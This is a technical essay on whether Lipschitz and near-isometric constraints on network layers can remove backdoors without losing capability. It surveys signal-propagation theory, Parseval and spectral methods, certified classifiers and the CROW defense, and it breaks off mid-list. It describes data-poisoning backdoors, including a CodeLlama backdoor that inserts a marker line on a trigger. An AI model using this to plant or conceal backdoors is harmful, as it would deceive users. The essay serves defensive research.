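# Do constraints on signal propagation suppress rare conditional behaviors without costing capability?

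## Signal propagation, near-isometric layers and backdoors

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The lists between the input and the output are the network's hidden states. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own hidden state, which dozens of layers revise in turn before the model predicts the next token. Signal propagation is the study of whether a small difference between two inputs grows, shrinks or keeps its size as it passes through the layers.

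Researchers first studied signal propagation to make deep networks trainable. More recently, some have applied it to security. A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger is usually a small part of the input but has a large effect on the output, so the network must turn a small difference into a large one somewhere. Some researchers propose that a network whose layers neither amplify nor shrink differences cannot amplify the trigger's effect in this way. Evaluating this proposal requires some mathematics, because several conditions that sound alike permit very different networks.

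### How a layer stretches differences

Take a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs, $f(x, y) = (x^2,\ y/2)$. Its Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives, which tells how a small change in each input changes each output. At the point $(1, 1)$ it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Changing $x$ by 0.01 moves the output by about 0.02, while changing $y$ by 0.01 moves it by 0.005. The factors 2 and 0.5 are the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks inputs along its principal directions. Here those directions are the two axes, but for most matrices they are tilted and have to be calculated. The largest singular value, 2, is the spectral norm, the most the matrix can stretch any input. Changing both inputs by the same amount gives a stretch between the two extremes, about 1.46.

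The Jacobian depends on the input at which it is computed. At $x = 3$ the toy layer's Jacobian has singular values 6 and 0.5, and at $x = 0$ one of them is 0. The Lipschitz constant describes the layer as a whole. It is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of inputs, and a function is $L$-Lipschitz if this ratio never exceeds $L$. The toy layer is not $L$-Lipschitz for any $L$ because its slope in $x$ grows without limit, even though the slope is finite at every point. A bound that holds at the inputs someone checked may therefore fail at others, which matters for behaviors that appear only on rare inputs.

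### Gains multiply with depth

By the chain rule of calculus, the Jacobian of a whole network is the product of the Jacobians of its layers, each taken at the hidden state that reaches it:

$$J_{\text{network}} = J_L\, J_{L-1} \cdots J_2\, J_1 .$$

A small difference $\delta$ at the input therefore arrives at the output as roughly $J_L \cdots J_1\,\delta$. The same rule holds in a transformer, where the matrices have many rows and columns because they include the effects of tokens' hidden states on one another through attention.

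The gains of successive layers multiply. If each layer of a 32-layer network stretches a given difference by a factor of 1.1, the difference ends up $1.1^{32} \approx 21$ times as large. With a gain of 1.01 per layer, it ends up only about 1.4 times as large, and with a gain of 0.9, about 3 percent of it is left. This is why a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with its depth, as Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Parseval Networks*.

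The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the end-to-end gain, and a network reaches it only if each layer's most-stretched output lies along the direction that the next layer stretches most. Applying the matrix above twice gives a maximum stretch of 4, but adding a quarter turn between the two applications preserves every length, because the second application shrinks the direction that the first stretched. *MSign* (2026) reports alignment between layers in a small GPT-style model deliberately set up to fail, where the Jacobians of adjacent layers grew more aligned before the gradients exploded and continued to align during the explosion. Per-layer gain is therefore a poor guide to end-to-end gain unless one also knows how the directions line up.

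Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured how gains compound across layers in a trained model with 27 billion parameters. The model used Hyper-Connections, a variant of residual connections. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so a copy of the earlier hidden state travels on unchanged. Hyper-Connections widen this path into several parallel streams, and the model learns a matrix at each layer that mixes them. When Xie, Wei and colleagues multiplied these matrices together, they found gains that peaked near 3,000; the training loss of the same design surged at around step 12,000. They then required each matrix to have non-negative entries and rows and columns that sum to one, and the peak fell to about 1.6. Their "gain" is the largest row or column sum of the product, which measures worst-case growth slightly differently from a singular value. It also covers only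 the mixing path, not the attention and feed-forward parts of the layers. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) models use the same constraint.

### A theory about getting training started

Training adjusts a network's weights by sending an error signal backward from the output. At each layer, the signal is multiplied by the transpose of the layer's Jacobian, which has the same singular values as the Jacobian itself. A network that amplifies small input differences therefore also amplifies error signals in some directions, and a network that shrinks input differences also shrinks error signals. If the signal grows exponentially with depth, the weight updates become extremely large (exploding gradients). If it decays, the early layers learn almost nothing (vanishing gradients). For years these two problems limited how deep a network could usefully be.

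The usual remedy was to scale the random starting weights so that the mean squared singular value of the network's Jacobian stayed near 1. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) counts such initialization schemes, including the widely used Glorot and He methods, among the main practical results of signal-propagation theory. But the mean can be near 1 even when individual singular values are far from it. For example, a two-by-two matrix with singular values 1.41 and 0 has a mean squared singular value of about 1, yet it maps one of its two input directions to zero.

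Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, in which each layer is a matrix. With independent Gaussian weights at the right scale, the product of the layers preserves the length of a typical vector. As depth grows, however, nearly all the product's singular values approach zero while a few become very large, so the network amplifies a few directions and nearly eliminates the rest. A product of orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly combined with a reflection) is also orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1 at any depth. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits. The number of training steps needed grew with depth when the starting weights were Gaussian but levelled off when they were orthogonal. They used the term dynamical isometry for the condition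 in which as many singular values of the end-to-end Jacobian as possible are close to one constant, usually taken to be 1.

Real networks apply nonlinear functions between the matrices. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) derives the full distribution of singular values for such networks. Networks that use ReLU, a popular function that replaces negative numbers with zero, cannot achieve dynamical isometry. At the start of training, ReLU switches off about half the units for any given input, and even when the mean squared singular value is exactly 1, the largest squared value grows in proportion to depth. Networks with S-shaped functions such as tanh can achieve isometry if their weights are orthogonal. In the calculation for a simplified tanh, isometry comes from keeping the signals small enough that nearly every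 unit operates on the straight middle part of its curve, so the network starts out almost linear. On a standard set of small photographs, 200-layer tanh networks prepared this way learned orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks.

A year later, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time, in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*. They showed that a suitable random initialization was enough to train networks of 10,000 layers without residual connections or batch normalization, the two techniques that had until then made very deep networks trainable.

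*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) restates that an average gain near 1 is a weaker condition than isometry. Even when each layer's mean gain approaches 1, the end-to-end Jacobian can still fade with depth, and good behavior in every direction requires isometry. For transformers, Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated how the average squared size of the Jacobian grows from block to block. In the common design, LayerNorm rescales each hidden state before a layer processes it. The hidden state's own variance grows steadily with depth, so each new block makes a smaller relative difference, and the squared gain of block $b$ is about $1 + c/b$ for some constant $c$. The product of these factors grows mildly, like a power of the depth. If a tanh-like function replaces LayerNorm, the factor is about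 $1 + c/\sqrt{b}$, and the product grows roughly as $e^{2c\sqrt{b}}$, faster than any power. Measurements in a 128-block vision transformer typically matched the theory to within a factor of 1.25 in the middle and deep blocks. In training experiments, the tanh-like variant was more sensitive to depth and to the choice of starting weights.

In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) predicted from the starting weights alone which 60-layer language models would fail to train in either of two ways, and those models did fail. Either all tokens converge toward the same hidden state, or attention concentrates on a few arbitrary tokens.

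All this is good evidence about trainability, but little of it concerns the behavior of a finished model. The calculations describe networks with random weights, usually averaged over many random draws. Such a network has learned nothing, so it has no backdoor to remove or knowledge to preserve. The measure of success is whether training works and how fast. Alekseev notes that the same Jacobian describes how perturbations travel forward and how gradients travel backward. This makes a theory of gradients relevant to triggers. But a network that starts near isometry may not stay there after training, especially on the rare inputs that matter here.

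Pennington and colleagues come closest in this literature to a result about later stages. They tracked the singular values of their tanh networks during training and found that isometry present at the start persisted for a good while. Networks that started slightly away from perfect isometry preserved it better later in training, learned faster and were more accurate on new images than networks that started with perfect isometry. This is weak evidence, from small image models, that the ideal value of the constraint may not be its extreme value.

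### Upper bounds, two-sided bounds and small changes

Writers on this subject use "stable", "smooth" and "near-isometric" rather freely, and at least three conditions hide behind the words.

An upper bound on the singular values of a layer's Jacobian limits only amplification. If no singular value exceeds $L$ at any input, the layer is $L$-Lipschitz. Parseval networks, for example, hold each layer's Lipschitz constant to at most about 1. A layer that sends every input to the same output satisfies the bound for any $L$, but it destroys all information about the input. The constraint of Xie and colleagues also sets only an upper bound, a spectral norm of at most 1. It permits the matrix that replaces all the parallel streams with their average, which erases every difference between them.

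A two-sided bound also limits shrinking. In the formal definition, as *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) gives it, a function $f$ is bi-Lipschitz with constants $0 < L_1 \le L_2$ if

$$L_1 \|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|f(x) - f(x')\| \;\le\; L_2 \|x - x'\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. Close inputs stay close, and distant inputs stay apart. A near-isometric layer is one for which both constants are close to 1. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, who wanted networks that recognize unfamiliar inputs, gave each half its own job. The upper bound keeps hidden states from overreacting to meaningless perturbations, and the lower bound keeps them from ignoring meaningful changes. Nothing in the inequality settles which changes are meaningful.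 The lower bound forbids a layer to merge two distinct inputs whatever distinguishes them, and a trigger is one of the things that can.

A near-isometric layer has Jacobian singular values near 1 everywhere, but a layer can have such singular values and still violate the two-sided condition. For example, $|x|$ has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except zero, so its only singular value is 1 almost everywhere, but it maps 3 and −3 to the same output. Local measurements cannot detect this kind of folding, which ReLU layers can produce.

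The remaining condition is closeness to the identity map, meaning that a layer barely changes its input. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, a backdoor defense for language models, describe near-isometric layers in just these terms: the difference between consecutive hidden states is close to zero. The two conditions are independent of each other. A quarter turn preserves all distances perfectly and moves almost every point a long way. In the other direction, consider

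$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x).$$

The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the identity, but its slope, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, ranges from −9 to 11. It maps the inputs 0 and 0.001 to outputs more than nine times as far apart. So a small measured change in hidden states from one layer to the next does not by itself limit how strongly the layer amplifies differences between inputs.

A bound on how fast the layer's change to its input varies does limit how much the layer can stretch or shrink distances. A residual layer can be written as $F(x) = x + g(x)$, where $g$ is the part the layer adds. In *Invertible Residual Networks*, Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) proved that if $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz with $L < 1$, then $F$ stretches distances by at most $1 + L$ and its inverse stretches them by at most $1/(1 - L)$. The layer therefore multiplies the distance between any two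 inputs by a factor between $1 - L$ and $1 + L$. In the sine example, $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the result does not apply.

Even this guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $L = 0.1$, each layer scales differences by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which most people would call near-isometric. After 32 layers, the guaranteed range is 0.034 to 21. The upper constant is then more than 600 times the lower one, a ratio that *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) calls the distortion. An actual network may do far better than this worst case, but proving that small differences stay small across a deep network requires either per-layer bounds much tighter than 10 percent or a bound on the whole network.

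### Backdoors and their respectable relatives

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add examples that pair a trigger with the behavior they want, and the model learns the pairing through ordinary training. Min and colleagues built a backdoor for CodeLlama, a family of code-writing models. When a request contained a hidden trigger, the model inserted the line `print("pwned")` into the Python code it produced, as a harmless stand-in for malicious code. They describe poisoning only 500 instructions in a training set of 52,000.

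The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears. For the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, it was about 73 percent before any defense. The ASR means little without the rate at which the same behavior appears when the trigger is absent. A model that added the planted line to every program would have an ASR of 100 percent, but any user would notice the problem at once, and a backdoor is dangerous because the model otherwise seems normal.

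In terms of signal propagation, a backdoor is a pair of nearby inputs, one with the trigger and one without, whose outputs are far apart. How near the inputs are depends on how distance is measured. Text comes in whole tokens, which the model converts into vectors, so adding a trigger changes the input by a finite amount. The Jacobian only approximates the effect of such a change on the output, while a Lipschitz constant bounds it. Subject to that caveat, the intuition behind the proposal is that if amplification is limited, a small difference between inputs cannot become a large difference between outputs.

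A behavior is rare and conditional if it appears only on a small, specific set of inputs. Backdoors fit this description, but so do many behaviors that nobody wants to remove, including the following.

- **Refusals.** A model that helps with nearly every chemistry question should decline a few of them, and the request it declines may differ by one word from a request it should answer.
- **Rare facts.** Change the surname in a question about where someone was born, and the right answer changes completely. The model may have seen the fact only a handful of times in training.
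- **Exception handling.** The year 1900 was not a leap year and 2000 was. A program that works on every list except the empty one has a bug, and a model that writes good code has to notice that single case.

In each of these cases, a small change in the input should cause a large change in the output, but that input change is usually absent. Jacobians and Lipschitz constants do not indicate who introduced a behavior or whether it is harmful. If constraining them removes backdoors and spares refusals, the two must differ in some other way. Planted behaviors may need sharper amplification than learned ones, occupy other directions in the hidden states, or rest on less training data. Whether any of these explanations is true is an empirical question.

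### Two claims to judge separately

The proposal thus contains two claims, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for the other.

Selective suppression is the claim that the constraint removes rare, harmful triggered behaviors while useful behaviors of similar rarity and sharpness survive. A fall in the attack success rate is necessary to show this but far from sufficient, since a network that ignored its input would have a rate of zero. Evidence for the claim would have to compare the backdoor with matched benign behaviors in the same model, before and after the constraint is applied. These could include refusals that hinge on a word and facts that appeared in training as rarely as the poisoned examples did. The evidence would be more convincing if an equally strong intervention of another kind, such as ordinary retraining on clean data, did not produce the same pattern. If it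 did, the constraint on signal propagation may not be what caused the effect.

The claim of no lost capability means that a constrained network learns as much overall, and performs as well on ordinary tasks, as an unconstrained one of the same size and training. Benchmarks can test this fairly directly, but they are a poor test of selectivity. Completely losing a behavior that matters on one input in 10,000 lowers average accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, far below the noise of most evaluations. A model can therefore lose rare facts along with its backdoor without a noticeable change in its benchmark scores.

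A constraint might also preserve useful rare behaviors as well as any method could, yet make the network a few percent worse at everything. Whether to use it would then depend on whether its benefits justified that loss. Or a constraint might leave capability intact because it barely restricts the network, and fail to remove the backdoor for the same reason.

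## Methods that limit how much a layer amplifies its input

How strongly a constraint restricts a network depends largely on what it does to the singular values of the weight matrices. Every matrix $W$ factors as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. Computing this factorization after every training step would be slow, but the singular values can be changed without it. The product $WW^\top W$ equals $U\Sigma^3V^\top$, which has the same $U$ and $V$ as $W$ but cubes each singular value. Adding multiples of $W$ and $WW^\top W$ therefore applies the same polynomial to every singular value. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, use this fact to treat several old and new methods as different functions of a singular value.

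### Four functions of a singular value

Take a weight matrix with singular values 1.3, 0.8 and 0.2.

Weight decay, the oldest of these methods, multiplies all the weights by a number slightly below 1 at every training step. With a factor of 0.99, the three values become 1.29, 0.79 and 0.20. A gradient step can add more than the decay removes, so weight decay alone sets no ceiling on these values. It does set one if the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, limits the size of each update. Muon, a recent optimizer, keeps the spectral norm of each update at or below the learning rate $\eta$. If weight decay removes a share $\eta\lambda$ of the weights per step, growth and decay balance at a singular value of $1/\lambda$, and no value can rise above this. The more common optimizer AdamW does not control the spectral norm of its updates, so this ceiling is not guaranteed.

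Spectral normalization divides the matrix by its largest singular value, so the example's singular values become 1, 0.62 and 0.15. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* for systems in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. They estimate the largest singular value by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early leaves the real spectral norm slightly above 1. This has little effect on training stability, but it can invalidate a security guarantee.

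Spectral capping lowers only the values above a chosen ceiling. With a ceiling of 1, the example becomes 1, 0.8 and 0.2. Newhouse and colleagues approximate the cap by applying $x - \alpha x^3$ and then $x + \alpha x^3$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one round lowers 1.3 to 1.21, 0.8 to 0.79, and 0.2 by only about 0.00001. Muon limits how much each update can raise the values, so they can calculate the smallest $\alpha$ that offsets the increase. They prove that the ceiling then holds throughout training. They also tried resetting only the largest value after each step, but this doesn't guarantee the ceiling because several values can rise in the same update.

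Parseval training, from Cisse and colleagues, pushes every singular value toward 1, from below as well as from above. It penalizes the distance between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix. One gradient step on the penalty changes a singular value $s$ to

$$(1+b)\,s - b\,s^3 .$$

A value of 1 does not change. A value above 1 falls because the cubic term outweighs the linear one, and a value below 1 rises. With $b = 0.5$, a value of 1.3 goes to 0.85, then 0.97, then about 1.00. A value of 0.2 takes longer, going through 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80 and 0.94 to 0.995. All three values in the example end at 1. However, a value of exactly 0 stays at 0, and a large one can diverge. For example, 2.5 goes to −4.1 and keeps growing in magnitude. Brau and colleagues identify the case $b = 0.5$ as a standard algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal, which is safe if one first scales the matrix to a spectral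 norm of at most 1.

Cisse and colleagues used a much weaker push, with $b = 0.0003$ for their main image experiments. One step then lowers 1.3 only to 1.2997. Near 1, the remaining gap halves about every 1,150 steps, or roughly three passes through their training images, and ordinary gradient steps can widen it again in the meantime. So the method keeps the matrices close to orthogonal but does not strictly bound them.

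Of these four methods, only Parseval training raises small singular values. The others allow a layer to shrink some input directions to zero. Even if a weight matrix's singular values all equal 1, the layer may not be near-isometric. A ReLU after the matrix can still erase differences between inputs, and a matrix that turns 1,000 numbers into 500 must send half its input directions to zero.

Miyato and colleagues object to forcing all of a layer's singular values to 1. In a trained layer, these values show how much weight the layer gives to each direction, and an orthogonality penalty "destroys the information about the spectrum". Spectral normalization keeps the values in proportion. Their objection was to a penalty that Brock and colleagues used in 2016, which has the same form as the Parseval one, and Newhouse and colleagues repeat it against Parseval training itself. Forcing the values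 to 1 can also strengthen a backdoor. If a trigger's signal lies in a direction with a gain of 0.2, raising that gain to 1 makes the signal five times as strong.

The evidence is mixed on whether the lost information matters. Newhouse and colleagues used Muon to train small three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Spectral normalization and two versions of capping came within 1 percent of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay. The other methods, including a faster-converging relative of Parseval training, only came within 4 percent. Much larger networks in the original Parseval experiments showed no such loss.

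### Penalties on the Jacobian

Constraints on weight matrices hold for every input, because the weights do not depend on the input. However, the product of the layers' spectral norms is only an upper bound on how much the network amplifies its input, and it is pessimistic because it assumes that every activation function is always at its steepest.

A Jacobian penalty instead measures how strongly the whole network's output responds to its input, and adds a penalty term to the training loss if the response is too strong. Gulrajani and colleagues proposed a well-known version in 2017 for discriminators whose output is a single number. The Jacobian then has one row and one singular value, which is the length of the gradient. The penalty pushes this length toward 1 at points on the lines between real and generated images. Unlike a product of spectral norms, a Jacobian penalty accounts for cancellation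 between layers.

A gradient penalty acts only at the points where it is computed. Miyato and colleagues called this the method's obvious weakness, because those points depend on what the generator currently produces and shift during training. In their experiments, a high learning rate could destabilize the method. It also requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network. CROW's consistency loss, which penalizes the angle between a token's hidden states in consecutive layers, also acts only on sampled inputs. If the samples never include a trigger, such a penalty can affect the gain at triggered inputs only indirectly, through weights that those inputs share with ordinary ones.

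### What Parseval networks achieved

Cisse and colleagues wanted to protect classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house-number digits photographed from the street). The comparison networks had the same architecture with weight decay, batch normalization and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

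Parseval training also changed the residual connections. A Parseval network takes a weighted average of a layer's input and the output of its block of computations, instead of adding them. The weights are learned, non-negative and sum to one.

The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in the direction that most increases the loss. The following table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly at each perturbation size, which is the length of the change as an approximate share of the length of the image.

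| Data and network | Clean | 0.3% change | 1% change | 2.2% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.6 | 90.2 | 76.6 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.3 | 93.0 | 81.8 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.7 | 65.8 | 44.6 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.7 | 72.4 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 98.4 | 97.0 | 92.7 | 88.1 |
| SVHN, Parseval | 98.1 | 97.9 | 93.6 | 88.5 |

On both CIFAR datasets, the constrained networks were slightly more accurate on clean images and clearly more robust. On SVHN, they lost a quarter of a percentage point of clean accuracy. These results are good evidence that the constraint doesn't reduce capability on tasks measured by average accuracy.

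The robustness result is weaker than it looks because one-step attacks are easy to withstand. Brau and colleagues describe many defenses that worked against the attacks of their time but failed against better ones. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images, helped far more against the largest perturbations. It raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 84.9 percent, compared with 69.1 percent for Parseval training alone. Combining the two methods did not reliably improve accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at the largest perturbation, the combination scored 39.6 percent, while adversarial training alone scored 51.8 percent.

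The averaging in the residual layers also mattered. Networks with near-orthogonal weights but ordinary residual sums did worse than the unconstrained ones at the largest perturbation on both CIFAR-10 (61.4 percent) and CIFAR-100 (33.0 percent).

Cisse and colleagues measured how many dimensions account for 99 percent of the variation in the hidden states of fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. At the fourth layer, the figure was 0.5 percent of the dimensions with weight decay and 56 percent with Parseval training, which keeps the weight matrices near-orthogonal. They interpreted this as better use of capacity. It also means that the constrained network carries far more of the input's detail into its late layers, and nothing limits this to useful detail.

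A more recent experiment supports the link between the bound and robustness. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small CIFAR-10 networks that both classified about 45 percent of clean images correctly, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. As adversarial attacks grew stronger, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly. The networks were also trained with different optimizers, which may explain part of the difference.

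### Certified classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Later work on image classifiers replaced measured robustness with proof. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. If the function from image to scores is $L$-Lipschitz, the lead of the top score over the runner-up can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}L$ per unit of distance that the image moves. So the decision cannot change within the radius

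$$r = \frac{\text{lead}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$ and a lead of 0.35, the guaranteed radius is about 0.25. A large lead guarantees nothing unless $L$ is known. In one CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network has a lead of 10.2, but the lead vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 around the same image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guarantee out to a stated radius. The usual radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, which is equivalent to changing one color value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels.

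Such guarantees need strict bounds, so most designers no longer rely on a penalty. Some compute each weight matrix from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$ for any square matrix $\theta$. Others optimize the weights directly within the set of orthogonal matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) did this in *LipNeXt* to train 1-Lipschitz classifiers with up to two billion parameters. Their networks mix information between neighboring positions by shifting features sideways, because the authors prove that a shift (possibly with a change of sign) is the only single-channel convolution that preserves all distances. For the nonlinear step, the networks take the absolute value of some features. This keeps the bound of 1 but maps opposite values to the same output, so the layer is not bi-Lipschitz.

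On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues' 256-million-parameter model reached 85.0 percent clean accuracy and 73.2 percent certified accuracy at the usual radius. BRONet, a smaller classifier from 2025, had reached 81.6 and 70.6. With 512 million parameters and extra training images from a generative model, Hu and colleagues reached 92.7 percent clean and 81.7 certified. The corresponding figures on CIFAR-100 were 63.6 and 55.2. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, their two-billion-parameter model scored 57.0 percent clean and 41.2 certified. A version trained for a radius of 1 scored 41.0 and 22.4.

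The ordinary networks in the 2017 Parseval experiments correctly classified 95.6 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images and 79.7 percent of clean CIFAR-100 images. The best certified models are about 3 points behind them on CIFAR-10 and 16 points behind on CIFAR-100, although these baselines are older and unmatched. Larger models have narrowed the gap, and accuracy on a subset of ImageNet was still rising with width at the largest size Hu and colleagues tried. Strict bounds combined with training for wide margins evidently reduce accuracy more than Parseval training, which constrains layers only mildly.

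The bound $L$ becomes restrictive only in combination with a training loss that rewards leads of a certain size. Dividing every score by 32 turns a 32-Lipschitz classifier into a 1-Lipschitz one without changing any decision, and because the leads shrink by the same factor, the guaranteed radii stay the same. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained networks under different fixed values of $L$. The network whose confidence best matched its accuracy had a bound of about 32, while the network with a bound of 1 was much less accurate. They explain that where the right answer changes over a short distance, a network with a small $L$ cannot follow the change and spreads its probability over several classes instead. The right answer also changes over a short distance where a rare exception lies close to ordinary cases.

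None of these certificates rules out a backdoor. Turning a patch of three by three pixels from black to white changes the image by a distance of about 5.2, which is about 37 times the usual certified radius. Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a poisoned classifier confidently gives a triggered image the attacker's label, the guarantee covers that label too.

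### Why transformers are harder

In a plain stack of matrices and activation functions, limiting how much each matrix can amplify its input also limits how much the whole network can. This simple reasoning fails for transformers because they also have residual connections and attention.

Summing the outputs of parallel components adds their Lipschitz bounds (Large, Liu et al., *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, 2024). An ordinary residual layer, $x + \text{block}(x)$, therefore has a bound of $1 + 1 = 2$ if its block is 1-Lipschitz. After 32 such layers, the bound is $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion. Layers can reach this bound, since a block that returns its input unchanged turns $x$ into $2x$. Trained layers will rarely all double their input, but a proof has to allow for that case.

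The repair is a weighted average, as in Parseval networks, but with weights fixed by the number of layers $N$:

$$x \;\mapsto\; \frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\text{block}(x).$$

If the block is 1-Lipschitz, so is the layer, at any depth. The fixed weights also guarantee that the layer keeps at least $1 - 2/N$ of the distance between any two hidden states, even in the worst case, where the block's contribution directly opposes the direct path. With 32 layers, each layer keeps at least 15/16 of the distance, and the whole stack keeps between about 13 and 100 percent. This is a much tighter guarantee than 32 layers with an unaveraged 10 percent tolerance can give.

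The bound for the stack depends on how much each block can stretch a distance. It rises only to 2.7 if each block can double a distance, but to about $4 \times 10^{19}$ if each can stretch one a hundredfold.

Attention is harder to constrain. Each token produces query, key and value vectors. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values. The input therefore determines both the values and their weights. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that this function has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

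Their argument uses three one-number tokens, $0$, $r$ and $-r$, with all the learned weights equal to 1. The token at 0 has a score of 0 with every token, so its output is the equally weighted mean of the three, which is 0. If that token moves slightly toward $r$, $r$ gets more weight than $-r$, and the output also moves toward $r$. The rate at which the output changes with the token is the variance of the three tokens plus one third, or $(2r^2 + 1)/3$. This rate is 1 for $r = 1$, 67 for $r = 10$ and 6,667 for $r = 100$, and it grows without bound as $r$ increases.

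*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded, and attention does have a Lipschitz constant on a bounded set. The constant may be enormous, though. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, the known bounds on it grow with input size and sequence length. LayerNorm keeps the inputs to attention at a standard size, but its own gain grows without limit as the variation within a token's hidden state approaches zero.

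Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. If the same matrix produces the queries and keys, this version has a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs. When changes in input and output are measured by Euclidean distance, their bound on this constant still grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length.

The other repair changes only the divisor that attention applies to query-key dot products, from the standard $\sqrt{d}$ to $d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Newhouse and colleagues take this repair and the averaged residual connections from Large and colleagues. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ suits random vectors, whose dot products have a typical size of $\sqrt{d}$ when their entries have a typical size of 1. But training can align a query with a key, and then the dot product reaches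 $d$. With $d = 64$, a perfectly aligned pair has a score of 8 after dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ and 1 after dividing by $d$. Large and colleagues proved that attention with the larger divisor is 1-Lipschitz as long as the root-mean-square size of each input vector is 1. They measure distance by the token that changes most, so this is not a Euclidean bound.

The repair limits how selective attention can be. Because scores stay between −1 and 1, no token can receive more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, each token therefore gets less than 1 percent of the total, so a single head cannot attend to one token and ignore the rest. Newhouse and colleagues had to let weights and hidden states exceed unit size to reach competitive accuracy, and their guaranteed bound then grew enormously with depth. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified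 radii comparable to those of convolutional image models.

The methods differ in what they bound, in whether they also prevent shrinking, and in where the bound holds:

| Method | What it bounds | One- or two-sided | Everywhere or only on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | All singular values of a weight matrix, in proportion; a fixed ceiling only if updates are bounded | One-sided (upper) | Everywhere |
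| Spectral normalization | The largest singular value of a weight matrix | One-sided (upper) | Everywhere, up to estimation error |
| Spectral capping | Singular values above a ceiling | One-sided (upper) | Everywhere |
| Parseval training | All singular values of a weight matrix, pushed toward 1 | Two-sided for the matrix, but approximate | Everywhere |
| Exactly orthogonal weights | All singular values of a weight matrix, fixed at 1 | Two-sided for the matrix; the activation function may still fold or erase differences | Everywhere |
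| Jacobian penalty | The derivative of the whole network | Two-sided if the target is 1, otherwise upper | Only at sampled inputs |
| Averaged residual connections with fixed weights | The whole residual layer, if its block is 1-Lipschitz | Two-sided | Wherever the block's own bound holds |
| Attention scores divided by $d$ | The attention layer | One-sided (upper) | Only for inputs of unit size |

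## The argument that near-isometric layers remove backdoors

Min and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why their defense, CROW, should remove backdoors. CROW fine-tunes a language model on clean text and adds the consistency loss, which penalizes angles between consecutive hidden states. The argument has four steps:

1. A trigger makes a small change $\delta$ to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer.
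2. This change passes through the network as the product $J_L \cdots J_1\,\delta$, so it grows if the layers' gains exceed 1.
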